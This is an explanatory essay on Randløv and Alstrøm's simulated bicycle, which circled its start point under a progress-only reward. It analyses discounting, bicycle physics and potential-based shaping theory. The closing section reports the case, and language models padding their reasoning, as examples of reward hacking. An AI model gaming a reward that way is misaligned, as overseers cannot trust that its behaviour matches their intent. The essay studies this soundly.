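# Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle: how a reward for progress taught a learning program to ride in circles

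## What did Randløv and Alstrøm build, and what did the bicycle do?

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, described a program that learned to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments with the goal, they rewarded the program for riding towards it but did not punish it for riding away, and the bicycle circled near its starting point. After they worked out the cause and changed the reward, the program learned to reach the goal.

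Both worked at the Niels Bohr Institute, a physics institute in Copenhagen, where Alstrøm supervised a group on reinforcement learning and Randløv was a PhD student. Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task by trial and error, from rewards and punishments, without instructions on how to do it. The bicycle makes a good introduction to the subject, and Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, used it as one for readers of the Danish physics magazine KVANT. (The title means "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?")

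### Learning from rewards

Researchers call the learning program the agent. An agent is a mathematical abstraction, anything that can sense and act, but Randløv advised readers to picture a little tin robot, rather like an old Nilfisk vacuum cleaner. At each time step the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The simulation then computes what happens next and gives the agent a new state and a number, the reward. A negative reward is a punishment. A person has to write the reward function, the rule that produces these numbers.

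The agent also has a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning consists of changing the policy to increase the total reward, so anything the reward function leaves out matters only if it affects that total. In Randløv's example, an agent controlling a factory machine may learn to keep the temperature down because very high temperatures have led to punishment before, but it has no preference about the temperature itself. Similarly, staying upright matters to the bicycle agent only because falling lowers its total reward.

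Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1. Randløv set γ to 0.99 in *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up that used the same bicycle. A penalty of 1 for falling then counts as 0.99 if the fall is one step away, about 0.37 if it is a hundred steps away and less than 0.01 if it is five hundred steps away. An optimal policy earns the largest expected total of discounted rewards.

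Training by reward is attractive because the teacher doesn't need to know the answer. The most common way to train a neural network is to show it examples with the correct responses, but nobody has a list of correct handlebar movements for every wobble of a bicycle. Randløv wrote that a person who trains an agent by reward only has to specify which states are good and which to avoid. Her best evidence was the backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro had been developing since 1991, which played more than a million games against itself and came close to expert strength. In one opening position it played differently from the experts, and people who analysed the two strategies found that the program's was better. Such a method can also find ways to earn reward that its designer didn't think of, and specifying what to reward would become the hard part of the bicycle project.

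The drawback is that the agent gets very little information about what it should have done. If it turns the handlebars slightly to the right and is punished at once, it cannot tell from a single number whether it should have left them alone or turned them much further. Delay makes this worse. If the agent steers a little one way, then the other and back again before the bicycle falls over, it is very hard to say which movements caused the fall and which were helping.

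### The simulated bicycle

For the balancing task, the agent received five numbers at each step: how far the bicycle was leaning, how fast the lean was changing, how fast that rate was changing, how far the handlebars had turned, and how fast they were turning. It had no camera and no model of how bicycles work.

The agent could apply a torque (a turning force) to the handlebars and shift the rider's weight to one side of the bicycle. Randløv included the weight shift because a cyclist moving at a good speed often turns by leaning slightly into the bend, hardly touching the handlebars. Each control had three settings, so the agent picked one of nine combinations at every step.

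The simulation used the equations of a real bicycle with one simplification, a vertical front fork. On an ordinary bicycle the fork slopes, which helps the front wheel steer itself back under a falling rider. The vertical fork made the equations easier to derive, but Randløv noted that it also made the agent's task harder.

For balancing, the agent got a reward of 0 at every step while the bicycle stayed up and −1 when it fell. After a fall, the simulation put the bicycle back at the same starting place for another trial. The agent got no reward for riding well or for going anywhere in particular.

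### How Sarsa(λ) works

The learning method was Sarsa(λ), an algorithm named for the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The agent keeps a table with an entry, written Q(s, a), for every pair of state and action. Each entry is the agent's current estimate of the discounted total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Because lean and steering angle vary continuously, the table divides them into ranges and treats all values within a range as the same. The agent mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another.

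DTU's *Week 12*, a page of course notes from the Technical University of Denmark, sets out the update. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, finds itself in state s′ and picks its next action a′. It then has a slightly better-informed view of what the first action was worth, namely the reward it actually received plus the discounted estimate for the pair that came next. The gap between that and the old estimate is the error:

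δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

If δ is positive, things went better than the table predicted, and if it is negative they went worse.

The simplest version of the algorithm would correct only the entry for the action just taken. On a bicycle that would be slow, because the last movement before a crash is often blameless, and the mistake happened a second or two earlier. Sarsa(λ) therefore keeps a second number for each pair, its eligibility trace, which records how recently the agent used that pair. The trace jumps up when the agent takes the action and then fades, shrinking by the factor γλ at every step, where λ is another number from 0 to 1. When an error arrives, the algorithm corrects every entry in the table at once, each in proportion to its trace:

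Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδE(s, a)

Here E is the trace and α sets the size of the correction. Randløv described the traces as a kind of memory of recent choices and a good guess at how much each one was to blame.

In the macro-actions paper she used α = 0.5, λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, so a trace shrinks by about 6 per cent at each step. If the table is all zeros when the bicycle falls, the error is −1 and the estimate for the final action drops by 0.5. The estimate for the action ten steps earlier drops by about 0.27, and the estimate for the one fifty steps earlier by about 0.02. A single fall is weak evidence against any of these actions, since it also lowers the estimates of good ones. Over hundreds of falls, though, the good actions also occur in stretches where the bicycle stays upright, and their estimates recover.

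The algorithm makes its corrections while the bicycle is moving. As the textbook at artint.info explains, it does not wait for the end of an episode to compute them. This is useful because an episode may never end. Researchers had proved in 1992 and 1993 that the family of methods to which the traces belong would eventually settle on the desired behaviour under certain technical conditions. Randløv acknowledged that these conditions were narrower than anyone would like and that the process often took a long time.

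### Learning to balance

The researchers counted the task as learned when the agent kept the bicycle upright for 1,000 seconds, nearly 17 minutes. In that time it rode 2.8 kilometres, at about 10 kilometres an hour.

Early rides were much shorter than this. Randløv's Danish article plots the first 151 trials of one run, seen from above, and the longest ride is 7 metres, or about two and a half seconds. A later plot from the same run shows rides of 30 to 40 metres. Across 40 agents, learning took an average of around 500 trials, which Randløv describes as 500 falls.

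That figure is specific to one set-up. The macro-actions paper charts learning times for the same bicycle on an axis from 500 to 2,500, with each point an average over 200 runs. Later accounts may give different counts of practice rides, depending on which experiment they describe and whether the count covers balancing alone or both balancing and reaching a goal.

### Riding to a goal

Randløv and Alstrøm wanted the bicycle to reach a goal as well as stay upright. They warned in their introduction that this was harder than it might seem, because the agent has to balance and head for the goal at the same time. The agent now received the direction of the goal along with the state of the bicycle. When a bicycle is about to tip over, its position relative to the goal is irrelevant, and Randløv later suggested that this information might even distract the agent from the quick sequence of movements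 needed to keep the bicycle upright.

A more basic difficulty was that an agent that can barely stay upright will almost never arrive, so if the only reward comes on arrival, it has almost nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is shaping, which means giving extra rewards for partial progress. The idea comes from animal training. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997), which applied shaping to a mobile robot, described it as a technique in which well-timed rewards gradually adjust an animal's behaviour towards what the trainer wants. Someone teaching a dog to fetch might first reward it for looking at the ball, later only for walking up to it, and finally only for picking it up. The trainer watches the dog and stops rewarding the early steps once it has got past them, but a reward function written in advance keeps rewarding them at the same rate until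 somebody edits it.

Randløv and Alstrøm's first shaping reward gave the agent a bonus for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. At the simulated speed, one lap takes between about 45 seconds and just under two minutes. The agent could therefore balance competently, but it made no lasting progress towards the goal.

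Randløv and Alstrøm gave two reasons for the circling. The first was the reward. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote, since the agent was rewarded for the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away. The second was that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable to ride. The agent lost a point whenever it fell, so a stable path helped it regardless of its reward for progress. This second reason tends to get less attention, but it affects how much the episode can prove, because the paper's explanation needs both the reward and the physics.

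Randløv and Alstrøm fixed the problem by penalizing the agent for heading the wrong way. In the revised reward function, the reward at each step depended on the angle between the bicycle's heading and the direction of the goal. It was slightly positive when the bicycle pointed roughly the right way and slightly negative when it pointed away, and both amounts were tiny compared with the penalty for a fall. With this change the agent learned to balance and then ride to the goal, and the paper's abstract reports the combined problem as solved. The paper covers the circling in a short passage, from which Randløv and Alstrøm drew a practical lesson for others in their field, that reward functions have "to be designed with great care".

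### Later bicycles

Randløv later tried other ways to make hard tasks easier to learn. In the macro-actions paper, she had the agent form habits: if taking one action right after another had worked well before, it became more likely to repeat the pair. This cut the learning time on the bicycle roughly in half. In *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, Randløv (2000) left the reward alone and made the physics easier, so that the agent could start with a more forgiving version of the task and work up to the real one, as a child does with training wheels. This avoids the problem that led the bicycle to circle, because it adds no extra reward for the agent to collect, but someone still has to decide how to make the physics easier and how fast to remove the help.

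Researchers have since returned to the problem with stronger methods. *Toward Self-Driving Bicycles Using State-of-the-Art Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* replaced the table with neural networks but kept the same two controls, torque on the handlebars and a sideways shift of weight, for a 60-kilogram cyclist on a 15-kilogram bicycle. In computer animation, learned controllers can do wheelies and bunny hops. Recent work has also dropped the vertical fork and used the Whipple model, the standard benchmark for bicycle dynamics. One such agent follows a set path at speeds from 2 to 7 metres per second, keeping its bicycle upright by steering alone, with no stabilising aids. It was trained by moving from easier tasks to harder ones, a method now called a curriculum, and its test paths included slaloms and full circles.

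## Why would a reward for progress produce circles?

The usual explanation is that circling brought more reward than riding to the goal. An agent that gains reward for riding toward the goal and loses none for riding away can collect the same reward on every lap, while reaching the goal ends the ride. But circling is the better choice only if the agent values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones, and the bicycle agent probably didn't.

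### What a lap earns

Randløv and Alstrøm described their first shaping reward only in words, so any calculation has to start from a reconstruction. Suppose the agent receives 1 for every metre it gains towards a distant goal and 0 for every metre it loses, and the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres. During the half of the lap that heads towards the goal, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer and the agent earns 60. During the other half, the bicycle moves 60 metres away, but the agent loses no reward. Each further lap earns another 60, for as long as the bicycle stays up.

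If the goal is 1,000 metres away, a straight ride earns 1,000 and ends. The circling agent is ahead after 17 laps, with 1,020, if we ignore any bonus for arrival and count late rewards the same as early ones. Those laps take about 19 minutes at the bicycle's speed, compared with six for the straight ride, so the ride also has to last long enough for circling to earn more. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, the time at which balancing counted as learned, the circling agent would finish with less than 900.

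A penalty for riding away from the goal on the return half of each lap would cancel the reward gained by circling. Randløv later used a similar penalty for a different purpose. In *Combining Reinforcement Learning with a Local Control Algorithm*, Randløv, Barto and Rosenstein (2000) trained an agent to swing up a double pendulum, two rods hinged end to end. The agent earned 1 point for bringing the pendulum into a region where a second, hand-designed controller could take over, and lost 2 if the pendulum left the region again. The penalty was meant to teach the agent which parts of the region the second controller couldn't handle, but it also meant that the agent would lose points if the pendulum repeatedly entered and left the region.

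Even without a penalty, circling earns reward slowly. A circle of radius r gains 2r metres for every 2πr metres ridden, which is 1/π, or about 32 per cent, of what a straight ride earns over the same distance. The radius cancels out, so tight and wide circles earn at the same rate. This reward therefore doesn't explain why the circles Randløv and Alstrøm saw had radii of 20 to 50 metres.

Circling the starting point isn't the best way to exploit the reward either. An agent that repeatedly rode straight towards the goal, turned round just short of it and rode straight back would earn reward on nearly half the distance it covered. If the bonus was instead a fixed amount for every step on which the bicycle pointed within 90 degrees of the goal, a circle would also earn reward on half its distance, but a slow inward spiral around the goal would earn it on the whole distance.

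### What discounting does to the incentive

The comparison so far gives a reward 19 minutes away the same weight as an immediate one. The 1998 paper reports parameter values of 0.95 and 0.99, one of which is the discount factor, γ. It was probably 0.99, since Randløv used that γ for the same bicycle in the macro-actions paper. The larger value isn't necessarily γ, because the pendulum agent had a λ of 0.99 and a γ of 0.98. If the bicycle agent's γ was 0.95, it discounted future rewards more heavily, which strengthens the argument below.

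The length of a time step is less certain. Martin's *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm* (2003) applied a different learning method to Randløv and Alstrøm's task and used a simulator step of 0.01 seconds. The 1998 simulation may have used the same value. Randløv wrote in the Danish article that the bicycle agent made a choice at every time step, unlike the pendulum agent, which held each action for 20 simulator steps.

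If a step is 0.01 seconds and γ is 0.99, a reward one second away is a hundred steps away and keeps about 37 per cent of its value. A reward ten seconds away keeps about 0.004 per cent. A lap of the 30-metre circle takes 67 seconds, so the second lap is worth essentially nothing to an agent starting the first, and the endless supply of laps gives circling almost no advantage. It also makes essentially no difference that a straight ride will end in six minutes. The agent's choice depends on how fast it earns reward over the next second or two, and riding straight at the goal earns it faster.

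Assuming that both are equally safe, circling would beat a straight ride of 1,000 metres only if a reward still had half its value after nearly eleven minutes. With steps of 0.01 seconds, that requires a discount factor γ of about 0.99999.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact length of a step. With γ at 0.99, a step would have to last more than nine seconds for circling to be the better strategy. Martin found that the bicycle falls over in an average of 1.74 seconds if nobody steers or shifts weight, so an agent that could act only once every nine seconds would never have learned to balance.

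But discounting also makes the advantage of riding straight very hard to learn. On the 30-metre circle, the bicycle's heading changes by only about 5 degrees a second. When the bicycle points directly at the goal, the discounted value of going straight is 2.8 (0.028 metres a step, multiplied by 100), and the value of staying on the circle is about 2.78. The agent would have to learn this difference from noisy experience.

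When the bicycle points directly away from the goal, the agent earns nothing until it has turned through a quarter of a circle. On its usual path that takes 17 seconds, and a reward that far in the future counts for only a ten-millionth of its full value. A much sharper turn, with a radius of 5 metres, would take under 3 seconds, and the reward would keep about 6 per cent of its value. But the bicycle would have to lean about 9 degrees, and in Martin's version it counts as fallen at 12. So over much of the lap, the agent has almost no incentive to do anything except stay upright.

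A short horizon need not lead to circles if the reward improves with each small turn towards the goal. Martin's learner looked only about 1.5 seconds ahead. Its shaping reward penalised the square of the angle between the bicycle's heading and the goal, plus ten times the square of the lean, so turning slightly towards the goal helped at once, even when the bicycle was pointing the wrong way. A reward of zero for every backward heading gives an agent with a short horizon no such guidance. After 40 to 60 falls and one successful ride, Martin's learner consistently rode directly to the goal.

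### Why a bicycle might settle into a turn

Randløv and Alstrøm's second reason for the circling was physical: circles of a certain radius are very stable to ride. A moving bicycle stays up by steering towards the side it is falling to, which brings the wheels back under the weight. In a turn it has to lean inwards. Gravity pulls it further over, while the turning tends to tip it outwards, and at one particular lean the two effects balance. For a bicycle moving at speed v around a circle of radius r, that lean θ is given approximately by

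tan θ = v² / (g r)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the lean, steering and speed stay constant, the bicycle rides round and round. A small disturbance still has to produce the right steering correction, from the rider or from the bicycle itself, and how easily that happens depends on the bicycle's geometry and speed.

The circles need very little lean. At 2.8 metres a second, a bicycle leans about 0.9 degrees to ride in a circle with a radius of 50 metres, and about 2.3 degrees for a radius of 20 metres. Circles could therefore arise from a slight bias in how the agent balances. The bicycle goes straight only if its lean averages exactly zero, so an agent that leans a degree or two to one side on average will ride in a circle of about this size, even if nothing rewards it for circling. Such a bias seems likely in an agent that learns by trial and error from a table with coarse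 ranges and has only nine combinations of controls. The reward for balancing doesn't correct the bias, because that reward is zero for every path on which the bicycle stays up.

Some evidence suggests that the bicycle did this before it had a goal. The Danish article includes a plot of every ride in one balancing run. The run ended only when the agent could ride for 2.8 kilometres, but the plot covers just three-quarters of a kilometre from top to bottom. A straight ride of 2.8 kilometres would fit only if the picture were more than three times as wide as it is tall, so the trained agent probably followed a strongly curved path. Randløv doesn't mention circles in the article, though, and the path could have had another curved shape.

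Any reward that penalizes only accidents allows circling. The project log *Problem and Setup* describes a hobby robot that was penalized for hitting obstacles but got no reward for driving around. Under that scheme, a robot that drove in tight circles and never hit anything would get the highest possible score.

The penalty for falling would have discouraged the bicycle agent from leaving a safe circle. Suppose, for illustration, that the progress bonus was 0.001 a step and the penalty for a fall was 1. With γ at 0.99, an uninterrupted ride towards the goal is worth 0.1. Straightening out at the best point of a 30-metre circle would raise that value by less than 0.001, so an additional one-in-a-thousand chance of falling straight away would cancel the benefit. Sarsa(λ) also learns from the actions the agent takes, including its occasional experiments. If experimenting on a stable circle often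 ends in a fall, the agent will give leaving the circle a low estimated value, even if a skilled rider could leave it safely.

### Exploit or habit?

This leaves two possible explanations. The reward function may have made circling optimal, in which case a better learning algorithm would have found the circles sooner and stuck to them. Or riding to the goal may have earned more, but the agent had settled into a stable habit that the reward was too weak to correct. In that case, an agent with a better algorithm and the same reward function would have ridden to the goal.

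The policy an agent learns can be far from the optimal one. In the pendulum work, Randløv and colleagues considered a reward of −1 for every time step spent away from the target position and 0 at the target. The best policy under that reward is to reach the target quickly and stay there, which is what they wanted. But they judged the task effectively unlearnable for a simple agent, because it would hardly ever get close enough to the target to discover the higher reward there.

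The best evidence that the circling was a habit comes from the agents that did reach the goal. According to Martin, Randløv's policies tended to ride in circles that drifted towards the goal, covering about 7 kilometres to reach one 1 kilometre away. Since these policies reached it, they presumably came from training with a penalty for heading the wrong way. With that penalty, the gains and losses of a lap roughly cancel, so the agents kept circling even though it earned them almost nothing. Cook, in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, complained that an earlier reinforcement learner had needed 1,700 practice rides and still couldn't ride in a straight line.

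The bicycle's physics allows straight riding without much difficulty. Martin generated 100,000 random policies, each a simple weighted sum of the quantities describing the bicycle's state, including the acceleration of its lean. Of these, 549 reached the goal on all 30 attempts, typically riding 1,009 metres to cover the kilometre. Somewhat more, 0.89 per cent, rode stably without reaching the goal. Unlike the 1998 agent, these policies could adjust the controls smoothly, so the agent's difficulty with straight lines may have come partly from its table and its nine actions.

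Randløv and Alstrøm's remark that the reward function rewarded the circling is true whether or not another policy would have earned more. The parameter values are strong evidence against the explanation that the agent circled because the laps never run out, but they don't rule out that circling was optimal because it was safer. If leaving the circle carried even a small extra risk of falling, and the progress bonus was small enough, the best policy might have been to keep circling. Deciding this requires the exact size of the first bonus and the chance of a fall on each path.

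A rerun of the simulation could settle whether circling was optimal under the first reward function. Someone would need to train the agent with that function until it circles, then compare its score with that of a policy that rides competently to the goal, using the same starting states and the original discount factor. If the goal-seeking policy scores higher, circling was not optimal. A higher score for the circling policy would not prove it optimal, because other policies might do better still. A second run without the progress bonus would test directly whether the circles came from learning to balance, since circles of the same size should then still appear.

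## How did Ng, Harada and Russell rule such loops out?

A year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add to any task without changing its optimal policies. They identified rewards computed from the change in a potential, a number that the designer assigns to every state. Such a reward gives an agent no added incentive to go round a loop. But the best policies still depend on the original reward function, which is a serious limitation for a bicycle agent that discounts heavily.

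### The failures they wanted to explain

Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lack this form. Klassen's (2016) lecture on the paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle's problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move earns a reward of −1, and entering the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move to the right, a move right earns 2 and a move left still earns −1. Moving right and then back left therefore earns 1 in total, so without discounting the agent never has a reason to finish.

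People often tell a second story alongside the bicycle, and usually cite Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper for it. A soccer robot trained by David Andre and Astro Teller got a reward for touching the ball and supposedly learned to stay beside it, touching it as often as possible. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999), the published account of their simulated team, doesn't mention this behaviour, but describes a scoring system that would have discouraged it. Players got credit for approaching and kicking the ball, but Andre and Teller scaled each kind of success to outweigh all the lesser ones combined, so a team that could score goals had almost nothing to gain from extra kicks. That works if the designer can cap every bonus, but Ng and colleagues wanted a guarantee that didn't depend on the size of the bonus.

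### Why the extra reward cancels

A task (technically a Markov decision process) comes with its own reward function, R. The designer adds a shaping reward F and trains the agent on R + F, but still wants a policy that does well on R alone. For a move from state s to state s′, the potential-based shaping reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential. Suppose the agent starts in s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and s₃. With each step's reward discounted for its delay, the shaping adds

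[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)]

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way. However long the ride, only the two ends survive. After T steps the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows. Over an endless ride, the shaping therefore adds −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. This holds for every path, so it also holds for the average over paths when actions have random outcomes. Shaping changes every policy's expected total by the same amount, so the policies keep the same ranking.

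Klassen gives a different proof, which shows what happens to individual actions. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which E is the average over possible next states:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F(s, s′) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

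This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the same.

### A loop between two states

The formula includes γ because later rewards are discounted. If state A has potential 0, state B has potential 10, and γ is 0.9, moving from A to B gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and moving back gives 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The second reward comes one step later and is discounted by 0.9, so the round trip is worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 at the start.

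A designer who rewarded every gain in potential and penalized every loss by the same amount would give +10 and then −10. The round trip would be worth 10 − 0.9 × 10 = +1, because the penalty comes later and is discounted. Equal rewards and penalties cancel exactly over a loop only when there is no discounting.

This can change what the agent should do. Suppose the task itself gives a reward of 0.5 for every step the agent stays in A and nothing otherwise, so that staying forever is worth 5. Under the plain gain-and-loss rule, moving to B and staying there is worth 10, so the agent should move. Under the potential-based rule, the move earns 9, and each later step in B earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Those later steps are worth −9 in total, so the shaping adds nothing and the agent should stay in A.

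*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the field, corrects the common overstatement that a loop earns no shaping reward. Individual moves can earn a large shaping reward, and the total for one lap depends on where it starts. A round trip from B earns −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9. Repeating it for ever earns −10 in total, the same as staying in B for ever. The agent can't improve its total by looping, because shaping adds the same amount to every alternative from the same starting state.

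### Why no other form is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved that for any shaping reward without this form, there is some task in which adding it makes a suboptimal policy look best.

Pick a state E in which the agent can come to rest. From any other state s, compare going straight to E with going there through some state s′. Write G(s) for the discounted total of F on the direct route, including anything F pays for resting at E. The route through s′ then pays F(s, s′) + γG(s′). If the two routes pay the same for every choice of s and s′, we can rearrange the equation to get

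F(s, s′) = G(s) − γG(s′)

and this is the potential-based form, with Φ = −G. So if F does not have that form, the two routes must differ somewhere. Say that the direct route pays 3 and the other pays 5. Now build a task in which these are the only routes and the original reward favours the direct one by 1. Once the designer adds F, the other route is better by 1, and the optimal policy has changed.

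The bicycle's first bonus fails this test, because a route with some backtracking collects more of it. But the converse guarantees only that such a bonus does damage in some task, which need not be the bicycle's, so the theorem doesn't show whether the circles were optimal. Bahrpeyma points out that people often read the converse as ruling out every other kind of useful shaping, when it only means that other kinds lack a guarantee covering all possible environments.

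Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much more freedom the designer has to change the rewards when the environment is fixed. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the designer can raise the reward for one outcome by 1 and lower it for the other by 1, because the average stays the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also harmless. More generally, any new reward function is acceptable if some assignment of values to states makes exactly the originally optimal actions come out best. But checking this condition, unlike using potential-based shaping, requires the designer to know which actions are optimal, which is what the agent was supposed to find out.

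### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any bounded potential, including a useless one. Ng and colleagues gave methods for building potentials from distances and from subgoals, and tested them on small grid worlds. As Klassen describes it, the agent started in one corner of a square grid and had to reach the opposite corner. Each step gave a reward of −1, and rewards were not discounted. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction.

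A good potential approximates the value of each state under the best policy. If the potential matched those values exactly, the best action in every state would have a shaped value of zero and every worse action would have a negative one, so the agent would only have to look one step ahead. Since an attempted move makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress on average, the estimate for the grid was

Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal in moves) / 0.8

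When the goal is 18 moves away, Φ₀ is −22.5. A successful step towards the goal raises the potential by 1.25 and has a reward of −1, so the shaped reward is 0.25, while a step away gets −2.25. The experiments compared learning with this potential, with half of it, and with no shaping.

In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Straight-line distance is a poor guide there, so the potential counted subgoals instead. With n subgoals done and an estimate t of the steps needed to reach the goal, it was

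Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

It starts at −0.9t and rises by a fifth of t with each flag. The 0.5 comes from assuming the agent is halfway to the next flag. The experiments also included a more finely tuned estimate. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) write in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* that this early work greatly improved training efficiency on grid worlds with well-chosen potentials.

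### A head start, which can be a bad one

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) describes the effect of shaping more simply. Suppose two agents keep tables of estimates. One starts with all zeros and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward, but starts with Φ(s) as its estimate for every action in state s. Given the same experiences, both tables change by the same amounts at every update. Their estimates for state s always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action, so a rule that chooses by comparing actions chooses the same way from either table. The result extends to Sarsa and eligibility traces, and so to the kind of algorithm that trained the bicycle.

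This is perhaps the clearest explanation of why loops stop earning extra reward. A potential is a first guess about which states are good, and the program corrects it with experience. If the program instead gets a bonus for progress and no penalty for retreat, it collects the bonus again on every lap, so experience confirms that circling is rewarded.

It also shows how a potential can harm learning. Wiewiora pointed out that in tasks with a goal, an agent whose estimates start too low may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the ideal potential, the true optimal values, on a 25-by-25 grid. An agent whose estimates started at zero learned quickly, but with estimates starting at 1 or −1, the agent had not settled on a good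 policy after 100,000 training steps.

The obvious potential for the bicycle, with Φ equal to minus the distance to the goal in metres, would have had this problem. Suppose γ is 0.99, the goal is 1,000 metres away, and the bicycle travels 0.028 metres a step, which assumes steps of 0.01 seconds. A step straight towards the goal then gives a reward of 10.03, and a step straight away from it gives 9.97. Both rewards are large and positive, so if the table starts at zero, almost any action the agent tries first will look good, and the agent will tend to repeat that action whichever way it is heading.

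Müller and Kudenko recommend adding a constant to the potential. If the potential is 1,000 minus the distance, the same two steps receive rewards of about +0.028 and −0.028, as a designer would want. But once the bicycle is halfway to the goal, a step towards it receives −4.97. Müller and Kudenko show that, with discounting, a potential that varies continuously will always give some small changes the wrong sign. These rewards don't change the optimal policy, but an agent that is still learning may not find it any sooner.

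Results on harder problems are mixed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a simulated humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping, although the weight the designer gave the shaping terms affected the results much less.

Adamczyk and colleagues tried to free the designer from choosing a potential. Their method uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential, and updates it throughout training. They proved that a table-based learner converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), and reported faster learning on Atari games, with the best overall results at an η of about 2. The method may well work at the settings used in those experiments, but the evidence is empirical because the proof doesn't cover them. When γ is 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005, and even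 the smallest positive η they tried on Atari, 0.5, is within the proven range only if γ is below a third.

### When the ride ends

The cancellation left a final term, γᵀΦ(s_T), which vanishes over an endless ride. The term can matter when a training run ends, as many do, because the agent reaches a goal, falls over or runs out of time. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping added, moving from a neighbouring state with potential 0 yields 1,000γ for the worse ending and 100 + 10γ for the better one, so the agent should prefer the worse ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

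The remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state the run stops in, including when a time limit ends it. Shaping then again adds a total of −Φ(s₀) on every path, which restores the guarantee. However, it can also give a large reward for failure. If the bicycle's potential is minus the distance to the goal, a bicycle that falls 1,000 metres from the goal receives +1,000 from shaping and a penalty of only 1. A bicycle that stays up receives the same 1,000 in small amounts, so falling gains nothing in the long run, but an agent has little evidence of this in its first few hundred trials.

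### What the guarantee would have done for the bicycle

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original reward function, whether or not the designer wants them. If the bicycle's original reward were the one from the balancing task, circling forever without falling would already be optimal, and no potential-based shaping could change that.

Adding a reward of 1 for reaching the goal helps little when γ is 0.99. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a goal 1,000 metres away is about 36,000 steps off, so the reward is worth roughly 10⁻¹⁵⁶ at the start. Riding to the goal is optimal only if it adds practically no risk of falling, and even then the advantage is too small for any learning program to detect. Potential-based shaping would not change that advantage. With γ at 0.99999, the reward would keep about 70 per cent of its value, so the incentive that shaping is guaranteed to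 preserve would be substantial.

Randløv and Alstrøm's own repair did not follow the rule. Their reward for the bicycle's heading depended only on the current state, and such a reward can't be potential-based unless it is the same in every state. It could therefore change which policy was best, which was probably an advantage for an agent with such a short horizon.

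## What has the bicycle been used to show about AI, and does the evidence support it?

AI safety researchers cite the bicycle as an example of a program that learned what its designers rewarded instead of what they wanted, and the 1998 paper supports that. People also cite it to argue that more capable learning programs will find more mistakes like this in their rewards, but it is poor evidence for that claim. Later systems provide better evidence, including language models that padded their reasoning to collect extra reward.

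### How the story spread

Ng, Harada and Russell used the bicycle in 1999 to show why shaping needed a theorem, and researchers in that field have repeated the story ever since. They often write that the agent got distracted and rode in a loop to collect reward forever. Klassen's lecture quotes Randløv and Alstrøm to show that the problem isn't contrived, but the quotation stops just before they mention that circles are physically stable. Anyone who learned the story this way would think the reward was the only cause.

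Gwern Branwen, a writer and independent researcher, includes the bicycle in a long list of misbehaving programs in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Branwen mentions the physical stability but wrongly says the bicycle circled the goal, when it circled its starting point. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list that the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna compiled, repeats the entry almost word for word, including the mistake, and credits Branwen.

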